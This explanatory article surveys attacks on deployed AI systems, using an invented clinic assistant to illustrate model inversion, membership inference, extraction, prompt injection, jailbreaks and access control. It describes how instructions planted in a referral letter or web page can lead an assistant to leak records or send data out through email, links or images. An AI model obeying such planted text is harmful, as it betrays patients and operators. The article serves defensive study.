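# Attacks on AI systems: model inversion, prompt injection and missing access controls

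## What a deployed AI system is made of, and what an attacker can take from it

An attack on an AI system is an attempt to make a machine-learning model, or the application built around it, reveal information or act in a way its operator did not intend. Some of these attacks have no close counterpart in older software, because a model retains traces of its training examples and a language model receives instructions and data as a single stream of text. The field that studies them is adversarial machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers attacks that exploit the statistical nature of models and excludes attacks on the underlying servers, which it leaves to conventional security. A deployed system is open to both kinds of attack. Someone who steals the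 password to a hospital's database, for example, can take patient records without using any machine learning.

### The parts, in one invented clinic

A clinic with 30,000 patients might have an assistant on its website that answers patients' typed questions, searches the medical records and sends email in the clinic's name. The assistant contains two models. One is a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next, which the clinic downloaded from a company that publishes its models openly. The other is a small triage model that turns a patient's age, symptoms and history into an urgency score.

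The language model's training data was mostly text from the internet. The clinic then trained it further ("fine-tuned" it) on two years of messages between patients and the reception desk. The triage model was trained on the records of past patients. Training each model produces a file of numbers, called the weights, and anyone who copies that file has the model. Outsiders can normally reach the models only through two interfaces, the chat window and an application programming interface (API) that software at a partner hospital uses to request triage scores.

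Suppose a patient asks when her next blood test is and whether she should fast. The application combines her question with other text to build a context, which is all the text the language model gets for one answer. The context begins with the system prompt, the clinic's standing instructions about what the assistant is for. The application then searches a document store of leaflets, letters and scanned referrals and adds the passages that seem relevant, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The model may answer immediately, or it may output a request to use a tool, in this case a search of the appointment records. If it does, the application runs the search, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. This can happen several times before the patient sees a reply.

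A system that acts through tools in this way is an agent. Every action it takes runs under some account, so the assistant holds a key to the records database and the password to a mailbox. Security engineers call these accounts non-human identities because they belong to software rather than a person. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST draft (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), proposes a project on how to manage them. It leaves out systems that only retrieve documents and answer, presumably because the hard questions about identity begin when the software can act.

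An attacker may want any of four things from the clinic: the model, the data, the tools or the permissions. A rival might want to take the triage model rather than pay to build one. The data is in more than one place, which affects how it can be removed. The clinic can delete a letter from the document store, but deleting it from the training data does not change the weights of a model that has already learned from it. Vassilev and colleagues describe two remedies: retraining the model without the letter, which takes a lot of compute, and adjusting the weights to reduce the letter's influence, which takes less compute but gives weaker guarantees.

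Tools and permissions are easy to confuse. The email tool is valuable to an attacker because messages sent with it really do come from the clinic. Permissions determine what the account behind a tool can access. A patient at the keyboard is entitled to one record, but the assistant's account can perhaps open all 30,000, so anyone who can steer the assistant can use that access. Programmers have long called a program in this position a confused deputy. Some attackers only want to stop the service, not take anything from it. For example, the NIST catalogue includes an attack in which planted text makes a model do a long, pointless task before it answers.

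### Attacks on AI and attacks made with AI

A caller who uses an AI clone of a doctor's voice to deceive the reception desk is attacking the clinic with AI, whether or not the clinic has any AI of its own. A stranger who plants instructions in a document that the assistant will read is attacking the clinic's AI, and needs only a word processor to do it. A draft guide that NIST released in December 2025 treats securing AI systems, thwarting AI-enabled attacks and using AI for defence as three separate areas of work.

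Press reports are less careful to separate attacks on AI systems from attacks that use AI. IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026), the press release for the company's yearly survey of data breaches, has a headline about attackers who use AI, mostly for faked voices and images and for malicious software. The line beneath it is about attacks on AI systems, with more than 20% of organisations reporting a breach that targeted AI models or applications. Underhill (2026), in *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, put the survey's cost figures for attacks on AI models under a heading about "AI-Powered Cyberattacks". The paragraph notes that the AI systems were the targets, but a hurried reader could easily conclude that the attackers used AI.

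There is some overlap between attacks that use AI and attacks on AI. Vassilev and colleagues describe set-ups in which one model writes attacks against another and a third judges the results. But the clinic's defences against a cloned voice have almost nothing in common with its defences against a poisoned document, so a single figure for "AI attacks" is of little use in planning either.

### Queries only, or weights in hand

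Every visitor to the clinic's website has black-box access, which only lets an attacker send queries and see the answers. Someone who copies the weights from the clinic's server has white-box access, which means having the model itself. *SoK* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey and benchmark of attacks that reconstruct training images, includes in white-box access the architecture, the weights and the gradients, which show how a small change in any weight would change the model's error.

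Of the ten reconstruction attacks that Wen and colleagues compare, eight need white-box access. The other two work through queries, but they also need data that resembles the training set, and one of them compares the model's answers before and after an update. An attack that succeeds with access to the weights is therefore weak evidence about what visitors to the clinic's website could do, but much better evidence about what could happen if somebody stole the model file.

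Vassilev and colleagues call access between these extremes gray-box. The clinic's language model is an example, because anyone can download the original but not the version the clinic fine-tuned. According to the NIST catalogue, attacks developed on an open model sometimes also work on models that outsiders can only query. Black-box access also varies in how much it reveals. The chat window returns words, while the API returns a score, perhaps to several decimal places. The more precisely a model reports its confidence, the more information an attacker can use. Rounding the score therefore gives some protection, but the hospital loses precision it wanted.

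The terms also vary somewhat between papers. Vassilev and colleagues use "white-box" to mean full knowledge of the system, including its training data, while Wen and colleagues treat knowledge of the data separately from access to the model. Two papers can therefore both report a "white-box" result even though their researchers made rather different assumptions about what the attacker has. Researchers usually assume such a well-equipped attacker to test a system against the worst case, which is sensible as long as the result isn't presented as the ordinary case.

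### Six attacks that are easy to confuse

Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, sort attacks by direction. Some go from the model to its data, some from one model to another, and some use data to change what a model does. This scheme helps with the first four attacks below, but it includes only data and models, so it has no separate place for the clinic's mailbox or its database account.

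Model inversion uses a model's outputs or internals to infer or reconstruct sensitive data of the kind the model learned from. At the clinic, someone who knows a patient's age, symptoms and triage score could infer which entry in her history best explains the score. The inference may be wrong, so model inversion does not by itself mean that anyone's record has leaked. For models that sort images into classes, the best-known form of inversion produces a representative picture for each class. Vassilev and colleagues say that it cannot directly recover the training images, and Wen and colleagues report that other researchers have raised the same objection.

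In membership inference, an attacker who already has a particular record tries to determine whether it was in the training data. Wen and colleagues call this a decision problem and reconstruction a search problem. The answer alone can be harmful. The NIST catalogue gives the example of a medical study of patients with a rare disease, where taking part already discloses the illness. Similarly, if the clinic had trained its triage model only on kidney patients, confirming that a neighbour's record was in the training data would reveal that the neighbour had been a kidney patient.

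In training-data extraction, the attacker gets a generative model to reproduce passages or images it was trained on. For example, the attacker types half a sentence, and the clinic's assistant completes it with a telephone number from its training data that a real patient once sent to reception. The same number could also appear because the application had just fetched a letter containing it from the document store, and the model copied it from the context. The clinic can fix this second leak by limiting what the application fetches, but to fix the first it has to go back to the model's training.

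Model extraction copies a model's behaviour or its parameters by querying it. An employee at the partner hospital might send thousands of made-up cases to the clinic's API and train a copy on the scores it returns. The copy can be useful even if its parameters differ from the original's. Wang and Luan point out that a successful copy also makes inversion and the recovery of training data easier, since the attacker can examine the copy's internals freely and so has something close to white-box access to the original.

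The remaining two attacks target a language model's behavior. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's or user's. The attacker can type it into the chat window, for example to try to make the assistant ignore its system prompt and reveal another patient's record. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the text into untrusted content, which is material the system reads but neither its operator nor its user wrote or checked. For example, a clinic's assistant retrieves a referral letter from outside the clinic, and a passage in the letter leads it to send a stranger the correspondence of the patient who is using the assistant.

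A jailbreak, by contrast, is a user's attempt to make a model break its rules. For example, a patient might coax the assistant into recommending a dose of sleeping pills, which the clinic had told it never to do. Usage of this term varies too. Vassilev and colleagues class jailbreaks among the attacks that a system's main user carries out, but they also note that an attacker can plant a jailbreak inside a document, in which case the two categories overlap. Asking who wrote the text and who is harmed by it usually helps to tell them apart.

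### Who may do what

NIST's glossary entry *access control* defines the term as granting or denying specific requests to obtain and use information. It has two parts, authentication and authorisation. Authentication, as NIST defines it, verifies the identity of a user, process or device. Authorisation comes afterwards, and IEEE's explainer *Authentication* describes it as determining what an authenticated party is permitted to do. NIST's glossary also lists "authorization" as a synonym for access control as a whole. NIST's *least privilege* entry describes a limit on authorisation, under which users, "or processes acting on behalf of users", get only the minimum access their tasks require.

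The clinic's assistant is such a process. The patient logs in with a password and a code from her phone, which is authentication. The website decides that she may see her own record, which is authorisation. The assistant then queries the database under its own account, and the database checks that account's permissions, not hers. If the account can read every record, her login does not limit which records the assistant can retrieve.

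The clinic may well have written into the system prompt that the assistant must discuss only the logged-in patient's record. Other text in the context can override an instruction to a model, so the instruction is not an access control. An access control would sit outside the model. The application would attach the patient's identity to each search, and the database would return only her record. Vassilev and colleagues recommend designing systems on the assumption that a model with access to sensitive data may leak it.

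The minimum access is harder to determine for an agent than for a payroll program. Booth and colleagues ask how anyone can set least privilege when the actions an agent will need are not fully predictable at deployment. The question about the blood test requires one look at one record, but the next patient wants a letter sent to her employer, at an address the clinic does not have on file. If the clinic grants only the access needed for the first request, the assistant will soon have to turn patients away, but granting whatever might someday be useful would abandon least privilege. Booth and colleagues also ask whether a person who is allowed to use an agent is entitled to see everything in an answer it has compiled from several sources.

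### Five kinds of evidence

No single kind of evidence can settle how worried the clinic should be about any of these attacks. Theory can establish what is possible, but not whether anyone would take the trouble to do it. For example, it can establish how much a triage score must reveal about the history behind it, and how much added noise would hide that.

Laboratory tests measure how often an attack works against a particular model with a particular kind of access. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. This rate applies only to the set-up tested, and Vassilev and colleagues complain that results in the field are routinely impossible to compare because papers start from different assumptions. A flaw that researchers find in a product is closer to the clinic's situation, because it shows that a system people were using was open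 to attack when the researchers examined it, despite any defences its maker had added.

Evidence from the field, such as logs, scans and accounts of actual thefts, can show whether criminals used an attack before researchers did. But it covers only the attacks that somebody noticed, and some are much easier to notice than others. An email forwarded to a stranger leaves a trace in the mailbox, while in the clinic's logs, membership inference against the triage model would look like a run of ordinary requests for scores.

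IBM asked 602 organisations, all of which had suffered a breach, what happened to them and what it cost. The results describe breaches as the victims understood them, but cannot show how common breaches are among organisations in general. They also depend on how respondents use terms. A manager who reports a "model inversion" attack may not mean what Wen and colleagues mean by it.

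## Theory of model inversion: what a model's answers can reveal about people

Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, introduced the term model inversion in a study of warfarin, a blood thinner. The proper dose can differ tenfold between patients and depends partly on their genes. Researchers had published formulas in journals for predicting the dose from a patient's background and genes, but they often keep the patients' records to themselves. Fredrikson and colleagues wanted to know whether someone with only a formula and a few facts about a patient could work out the patient's genes.

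### The most probable explanation of a dose

Suppose the clinic publishes a dosing model for a blood thinner, and people with a certain gene variant need less of the drug. Three patients in ten carry the variant. For a woman of Anna's age and weight, the model predicts a low dose with probability 0.9 if she is a carrier and 0.2 if she is not. Anna's employer sees the box on her desk and learns that she takes a low dose.

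Before seeing the box, the employer could only have put the chance that Anna is a carrier at 30%, which is the prior probability. Out of a hundred women like her, 27 would be carriers on a low dose (0.3 × 0.9 of them) and 14 would be non-carriers on a low dose (0.7 × 0.2). Anna is one of these 41 women, so Bayes' rule gives

P(variant | low dose) = 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14) = 0.27 / 0.41 ≈ 66%

A normal dose would also have helped the employer, by lowering the probability of the variant to about 5%. Always guessing "no variant" is right for about 70 women in 100, while guessing from the dose is right for about 83. The employer still has roughly a one in three chance of being wrong about Anna.

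Real records usually have several blanks, so the attacker has to consider every way of filling them in. Fredrikson and colleagues' rule takes each complete record that agrees with the known facts and runs it through the model. It then weights the record by how common its values are and by how well the model's prediction fits the dose that the patient really takes. For each possible value t of the hidden gene, the attacker adds up the weights:

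score(t) = Σ P(y | f(x)) × p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … × p(x_d)

Here y is the known dose, f(x) is the model's prediction for the record x, and each p is the frequency of one value in the population. The sum covers the records in which the gene has the value t, and the attacker guesses the t with the highest score. The factor P(y | f(x)) accounts for the model's error, which an attacker can often estimate because researchers tend to publish it with the model.

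No other rule makes fewer wrong guesses on average if the attacker knows only this information. But multiplying the frequencies treats age, weight and illness as if they were unrelated. Jayaraman and Evans (2022) call this a very strong assumption in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* Fredrikson and colleagues accept that the rule may do poorly when the separate frequencies reveal little about how the values occur together.

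A model's output may also depend too little on the hidden attribute to reveal it. If carriers and non-carriers were equally likely to get a low dose, the box on Anna's desk would reveal nothing about her gene. Researchers use the word influence for how much a change in the hidden attribute changes the output. In *A Methodology for Formalizing Model-Inversion Attacks*, Wu, Fredrikson and colleagues proved that influence determines how invertible a model with yes-or-no inputs and outputs is, as long as the attacker knows every other input exactly. If that knowledge is even slightly unreliable, a highly invertible model can become almost impossible to invert. An extreme case would be a model that reports only whether a record contains an odd number of "yes" entries. Anyone who knows all the other entries can deduce the missing one with certainty, but someone who is unsure of a handful of them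 can do little better than guess.

### From one gene to a face

A photograph has far too many possible pixel values for anyone to try them all, so an attacker on a face-recognition model has to search. Where Anna's employer weighed two explanations of a dose, this attacker looks for an image that explains a name. Wang and Luan give the general form, which in simplified notation is

x* = the image x that minimises L(f(x), y) + λR(x)

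The first term, L, is small when the model assigns the image to the target class y, for example one named employee. The second term, R, is small when the image looks realistic, and λ sets how much realism counts. The inference is the same as in Anna's case. If L is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the name, and λR is the negative logarithm of how common such an image is, then the image with the smallest sum L + λR also has the largest product of fit and prior.

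Without the realism term, a search can end in what looks like random noise, even though a separate model used for checking puts it in the right class with more than 90% confidence, as Wen and colleagues show. Attackers therefore learn a prior from public photographs. They train a generator, a program that turns a short list of numbers into a plausible face, and search only among the faces it can produce. This improves the results but makes them harder to interpret, because a generator adds plausible detail whether or not the target model holds any. A sharp hairline in the result may come from the employee's photographs or from those of thousands of strangers in the generator's training data.

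The search also needs feedback on whether each small change to the input helped. *Robust Privacy* (2026) traces this feedback to how the model's answers respond to those changes. The confidence score is the obvious signal, but an attacker who sees only the final label can still get a rough signal by noting where the label flips. As a defence, the paper proposes releasing predictions that do not reveal small differences between inputs, so that an attacker cannot tell nearby images apart.

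### What counts as a reconstruction

Researchers have not agreed on what counts as a reconstruction. *Robust Privacy* requires "representative inputs" that reveal something about the training data, so a composite face could qualify. Wen and colleagues use a much stricter definition, in which the attacker must output a whole dataset. The reconstruction is exact if its distance from the real training set is zero, and approximate if the distance is within a chosen tolerance. They require the output to be the same size as the training set, because an attacker with unlimited guesses could list every possible image, which would include every training photograph but reveal nothing. They also measure how much of the training set the output covers, so that a thousand copies of one person's picture don't count as pictures of a thousand people. None of the ten attacks they compared achieved exact reconstruction.

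Other papers use the same vocabulary for attacks on people who may never have been in the training data. *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?* (2026) uses "inversion" to mean recovering an input from a model's output or from an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a model produces to represent the input, in this case a DNA sequence. The attacker trains a second model to undo the conversion. This threatens people who send their data to a model, even if the model's training data is safe.

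Statisticians already had their own meaning for "reconstruction". The privacy blogger Ted, in *Research highlights*, describes a theorem by Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim about published statistics. If an organisation releases enough reasonably accurate statistics about a dataset, an attacker can rebuild part of the dataset from them alone. A trained model is also a kind of summary of its data. *On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors and Trained Models* (2025) gives a theorem about which features of the data an attacker can recover from a model, which depend on the features the model uses. A reconstruction in this sense can be accurate in some respects and arbitrary in others.

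One way around the disagreement is to count only attacks so successful that nobody would dispute the breach of privacy. *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data*, by Dwork, Smith and colleagues, gives the example of an attacker who correctly guesses the sickle-cell status of 99.999% of the people in a database. Any technique that permits this has failed, whatever one's definition of privacy. But this standard doesn't settle Anna's case, where her employer got to 66%. Failed attacks are even harder to interpret. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) points out that a low reconstruction rate may mean that the model is private, or only that the attack was poor.

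A definition at the other extreme goes back to the statistician Tore Dalenius in 1977. Under this definition, a disclosure has occurred whenever a release makes it possible to determine a record more accurately than before (quoted in Bailie, Gong and Meng, 2024, *How Does Differential Privacy Limit Disclosure Risk?*). By that standard, the clinic disclosed something about Anna when it published its model.

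### The objection that this is only science

Anna may never have visited the clinic. The employer's calculation uses her dose, age and weight, and a pattern the model learned from other people, so it works equally well on someone the clinic has never treated. On this view, the clinic has published a fact about a gene and a drug and has not leaked information about any person.

Ten specialists in privacy and cryptography made this argument in a dispute over the US census. Critics of the Census Bureau's new privacy protection had shown that they could predict people's race or ethnicity from surname and address about as accurately with the protected data as with the old. In *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021) answered with the example of Mr. S, a 40-year-old smoker. Anyone who knows that smoking causes cancer can infer that his risk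 is elevated, but scientists established the link before he was born, so their work can't have violated his privacy. Saying otherwise, they wrote, would "define science to be a privacy attack". They added that such a prediction doesn't belong to the person, because it would change with the input if Mr. S were a non-smoker or a voter moved across the country. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) makes the same objection to any simple comparison of what an attacker knows before and after a release, because such a comparison counts learning general knowledge as a violation.

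Anna's own record may have very little effect on what can be inferred about her. Suppose the clinic built its model from 3,000 patients, of whom 900 were carriers, and that 810 carriers and 420 non-carriers took a low dose. The probability that someone on a low dose is a carrier is then 810/1,230, or 65.85%. If Anna was one of those 810 carriers and had refused to take part, the probability would have been 809/1,229, or 65.83%.

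To find out how much a model reveals about its training data in particular, researchers need a measure that ignores everything it reveals about people in general. Yeom, Fredrikson and Jha (2017), in *The Unintended Consequences of Overfitting*, define one through a thought experiment. Someone trains a model on a random sample of the population, then tosses a coin to decide whether to pick a person from the sample or from the population at large. The attacker gets the model and everything about that person except the hidden attribute, and has to guess it. The inversion advantage is the difference between the two success rates:

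advantage = P(correct guess | person from the training data) − P(correct guess | person from the population)

If the employer's method is right for 83% of women in both groups, the advantage is zero and the smoking argument fully applies. If it is right for 88% of the clinic's patients and 83% of other women, the extra five percentage points come from information leaked from the clinic's records.

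Such a gap can arise from overfitting, where a model fits its training examples better than new cases. For a patient in the training data, the predicted dose is very close to the true dose when the attacker enters the right version of the gene, so a wrong version is easier to rule out. Yeom and colleagues derive the size of this effect for a simple regression model. If a gene has two equally common versions whose predicted doses differ by 2 mg, and the model's typical error is 1 mg for patients in the training data and 2 mg for others, their formula gives the attacker a success rate of about 84% for the first group and 69% for the second, an advantage of 15 percentage points.

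The formula also shows a weakness of the measure. If the gene changed the dose by 20 mg instead, the attacker would nearly always be right about everybody, and the advantage would drop to almost nothing. A clinic that relied on this number alone would therefore get its best result when outsiders learn the most.

### Comparing attackers with and without the model

Wu and colleagues instead measure how much better an attacker does with the model than without it. This fits the usual view that a release is risky if it helps an attacker, but the result depends heavily on what the attacker without the model knows. In their account of the warfarin attack, that attacker doesn't know the patient's dose, so the gap measures the combined value of the dose and the model. For Anna, it would be the difference between 83 and 70 women in a hundred. Yeom and colleagues consider a version in which the attacker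 without the model knows both the dose and the exact statistics of the population. Anna's employer would then gain nothing from the model, since an attacker without it would also reach 83.

Yeom and colleagues decided against this comparison because it would make a model appear to leak more when it had only learned a real trend more accurately. They attribute what an attacker learns from a trend to the world, not the model. Wu and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their own approach, which covers one organisation's release but does not cover a second organisation that collects similar data and trains a similar model. They think what counts as a breach depends heavily on context.

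Jayaraman and Evans compared attacks on models with imputation, a method statisticians have long used to fill gaps in survey data by choosing the most likely missing value given the others. Imputation is a natural baseline because it requires data about the population but no access to the model. Attackers who could only query a model rarely learned anything that they could not have learned by imputation. Attackers with the model's weights did better than imputation when they had little population data of their own, because the model supplied the population statistics they lacked. It made no difference whether the person was in the training data.

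This result complicates the smoking argument, which is persuasive partly because everyone already knows about the link between smoking and cancer. Jayaraman and Evans accept that releasing a model adds no risk when the population pattern it contains is already public. But often the pattern isn't public, and then the employer could not have made the inference without the clinic's model. Jayaraman and Evans also point out that a person harmed by an inference doesn't care whether it came from her own record or from other people's. Anna would be harmed by losing her job over the variant even though she was never a patient.

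The distinction still matters for the remedy. Someone whose own record leaks can protect herself by withholding it, but that does not prevent an inference drawn from 3,000 other people's records. Jayaraman and Evans removed the most exposed people's records and retrained the model, but most of those people remained exposed. That leaves restricting who can use the model and limiting what it discloses. Both measurements are therefore worth making. The gap between members and non-members shows whether the clinic has failed the patients who contributed their data, while the comparison with imputation shows whether the model gives outsiders a new power over people in general.

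### Differential privacy as a bound on belief

Differential privacy is a guarantee about the first of these problems, the effect of a person's own record. It applies to a training procedure that includes some randomness. Take any two datasets S and S′ that differ in one person's record. The procedure satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every possible model m,

P(training on S gives m) ≤ e^ε × P(training on S′ gives m)

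The number ε, often called the privacy budget, sets how strict the guarantee is. If ε is zero, the two probabilities must be equal and the model can learn nothing from the data. A large ε allows one record to change the probabilities greatly.

Bayes' rule turns this into a statement about what an attacker can come to believe. As *What does ε-differential privacy mean?* explains, the odds of a hypothesis after seeing some evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is under that hypothesis than under its rival. Let the hypothesis be that Anna's record was in the training data, and the rival that someone else's record was there in its place. Differential privacy caps the likelihood ratio at e^ε, so

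posterior odds of membership ≤ e^ε × prior odds of membership

Suppose an attacker starts out believing there is a 1% chance that Anna's record was used, or odds of 1 to 99. With ε = 1, the odds can rise to at most 2.7 to 99, or about 2.7%. With ε = 8, they can rise to at most 2,981 to 99, or about 97%.

| ε | Largest factor by which the odds can grow (e^ε) | Highest belief from a 1% prior | Highest belief from a 50% prior |
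|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 5 | 148 | 60% | 99.3% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 97% | 99.97% |

The bound holds whatever else the attacker knows about the database, but it guarantees very little when ε is large, and companies often choose a large ε. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) reports that values of 7 or more are common in industry. It also notes that even an ε of 8 or more has defeated the best known membership attacks in tests. This is possible because the bound describes the worst case, and known attacks are much weaker than that. A company that sets ε = 8 is therefore relying on the weakness of known attacks, and no theorem guarantees that future attacks will be as weak.

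Yeom and colleagues prove a companion result for membership inference. Under differential privacy, an attacker's advantage can't exceed e^ε − 1. This advantage is the share of members the attacker correctly labels as members, minus the share of people drawn from the population whom it wrongly labels as members. With ε = 0.1, the limit is about 0.11. Since an advantage can never exceed 1, this particular bound adds no constraint once ε passes about 0.69.

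Differential privacy does not stop Anna's employer from inferring her gene. It limits how much the published model depends on any one record, and her record moved the employer's estimate only from 65.83% to 65.85%. Noise that hides a difference of that size still lets the employer arrive at about 66%. Wu and colleagues note that differential privacy is designed to let people learn correlations, provided that no individual's participation changes them much. Jayaraman and Evans acknowledge that it limits the gap between what an attacker can infer about members and about non-members, but it does not limit what an attacker can infer about both. When they trained models with ε = 1, their attack using the weights worked about as well as before.

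Enough noise will blur the population pattern too. Fredrikson and colleagues found that a small ε kept their attack from predicting genes accurately, but in simulated trials the noisier models raised patients' risk of strokes, bleeding and death. This conflict is hard to avoid because the employer exploits the same link between gene and dose that the doctor needs to prescribe. They conclude that when privacy and usefulness conflict this directly, no method of releasing the model will work, and strict control over who has access to it may be the best answer.

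## Theory of prompt injection: instructions and data in one stream of text

When a patient asks the clinic's assistant about a referral letter, the context may contain the clinic's system prompt, her question and the letter, each written by a different author. The model receives all three as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. The conversion depends only on the token, so "Send" becomes the same numbers whether the clinic's programmer or a stranger wrote it. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) point out in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* that nothing in those numbers records who the author was.

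*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that an application usually keeps a list of messages, labels each as coming from the developer, the user, the model or a tool, and then joins them into one string. The labels become more tokens in that string. The model learns from training examples to give text after some labels more weight than text after others, so it usually behaves as if there were a boundary. But this learned behavior is less reliable than a database's permission check, which applies the same rule every time.

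### From a translation trick to planted web pages

In September 2022 Riley Goodside showed that a sentence submitted for translation could make GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, abandon the translation and write something else. Warnings in the prompt about such tricks did not help. The next day the programmer Simon Willison named the problem in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). He argued that it was a security flaw because companies were already building products by adding a user's text to the end of their own prompts.

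Willison hoped for an interface with one input for instructions and another for data. A reader told him that one GPT-3 model already had separate inputs, and that text in the data input could still override the instructions. Four days after naming the problem, he wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat many other exploits but had no reliable way to beat this one. In April 2023 he added a note to his original article saying that separate inputs looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, to implement on the models of the time.

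In the early examples, the attacker was the person typing. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect prompt injection, which became possible once applications began to fetch web pages and emails. Microsoft's Bing Chat, for example, could read whatever page was open in the browser, and text on it that the user couldn't see could steer the chatbot. Greshake and colleagues compared processing retrieved text to running a stranger's program. They listed many harms besides theft. An injected model could give a false summary, recommend a scam website or stop working, and an email assistant could pass the instructions on to other people's assistants, as a computer worm does.

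### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Willison took the name from SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Suppose the clinic's website lets staff search for appointments by surname. A careless program pastes whatever they type into a command written in SQL, the language that most databases use. Someone who types a fragment of SQL in place of a surname can then add a command of their own. The cure is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a blank in it,

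appointments where surname = ?

and sends the surname separately. The database has settled what the command is before it fills in the blank, so it compares the contents with its list of surnames and never runs them. Nobody has to recognise a malicious surname.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous because it leads developers to expect a similar fix. A database engine carries out instructions, and it stores data or uses it in queries. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far. Developers can train the model to rank some text above other text, or highlight untrusted passages, but these methods impose a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology does not have.

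The job itself is also difficult. A surname needs no interpretation, but the clinic fetches the letter because its contents should change the answer. If the surgeon wrote that the patient should fast for 12 hours and repeat the test in six weeks, the assistant should pass that on and perhaps offer to book the test. It should not comply with another sentence in the same letter asking for her correspondence, though both are polite requests in ordinary English. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that a policy subtle enough for such cases would have to find new instructions inside the data and decide whether to follow each one. Those decisions require judgement, whereas a parameterised query does not.

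SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already depended on databases and few had protected them. Safer defaults came only after a decade of breaches. Developers are now adding language models to most kinds of application, and David C also worries that a similar wave of breaches may follow if they do not design their applications to withstand prompt injection.

### The confused deputy at the clinic

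A stranger who wants a patient's records but has no account on the clinic's database can write a letter containing instructions for the clinic's AI assistant. The assistant reads the letter while helping a patient and requests the records, and the database returns them because the assistant's account has permission to open them. Every access control has worked as the clinic configured it. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, considers such confused deputy attacks the most dangerous form of prompt injection.

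Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy by checking each request against the authority of whoever is behind it. The clinic can do part of this by attaching the patient's identity to every search, so that instructions in the letter cannot retrieve the other 29,999 records. Her own record is still exposed, because the assistant is legitimately acting for her. To protect it as well, the software would have to distinguish requests that came from the letter from those that came from the patient, but the model produces each request from a context containing both. For this reason David C calls language models "inherently confusable". He advises limiting what a model can do when an injection succeeds, and considering not using one at all where the remaining risk is intolerable.

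He also repeats a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, which limits a model to a party's privileges once it has processed that party's text. Under this rule, after opening the stranger's letter, the assistant could do only what a stranger can do on the clinic's website, such as ask for the opening hours. This would stop the theft, but it would also stop the assistant from checking the letter against a patient's record at her request.

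### Three conditions for theft

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three conditions for stealing data by prompt injection: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The untrusted content carries the attacker's instructions, and external communication gets the data out. The clinic's assistant meets all three conditions because it has access to records, reads referral letters and has an email account. Removing any one condition prevents the theft, but how much other harm this prevents depends heavily on which one is removed.

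Without access to the records, the assistant cannot leak them, but a malicious letter could still make it send abusive messages from the clinic's address. If it has access but cannot send data out, it could still cancel the patient's appointment or tell her wrongly that she need not fast. Removing the email tool is not enough to stop data from getting out, because a link that the patient clicks, or an image that her browser loads, can carry data to an attacker inside its web address. According to Willison, vendors have nonetheless fixed most reported cases by blocking the ways data can get out, which leaves the model as vulnerable to injected instructions as before.

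Keeping out untrusted content is the most effective defense because the stranger can then no longer influence the assistant directly. But a patient may still paste in text copied from an attacker's website. Costa and colleagues point out that a model can misread a request or make a needless tool call even when nobody is attacking it. Excluding untrusted content would also prevent the clinic's assistant from reading referral letters.

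Meta has turned the three conditions into a "rule of two", under which an agent should meet at most two of them in any session that does not require human approval. Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), described the rule at a security conference in June 2026. Poireault (2026) reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* that Fogel thought the rule helped to limit damage but was not a complete defence, since researchers had already shown attacks that needed only two of the conditions. Two may be enough if the attacker wants something other than data.

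### Can anyone remove the flaw from the model?

*Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a September 2026 survey by Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, still described language models as unable to reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted text. Many practitioners doubt that this will ever change completely. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) calls the problem "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Pant and colleagues go further and offer a proof that models of the usual design can never prevent it perfectly. The proof rests on three premises, each open to a serious objection.

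They begin with the premise that trusted and untrusted text look too similar inside the model for anything to tell them apart without error. Imagine the best possible detector, which sees one of the model's internal representations and has to decide whether it came from a trusted source. If both kinds of source are equally common, its error rate is

error = ½ × (1 − TV)

TV is the total variation distance between the two kinds of source. It is 0 if they produce every representation equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same one. At a TV of 0.9, even the best detector is wrong 5% of the time, and only at a TV of 1 can it be perfect. The two kinds of source clearly overlap in single tokens. Pant and colleagues found that between 62% and 82% of the tokens in a collection of system prompts also appeared in users' messages, depending on how the model divides up text.

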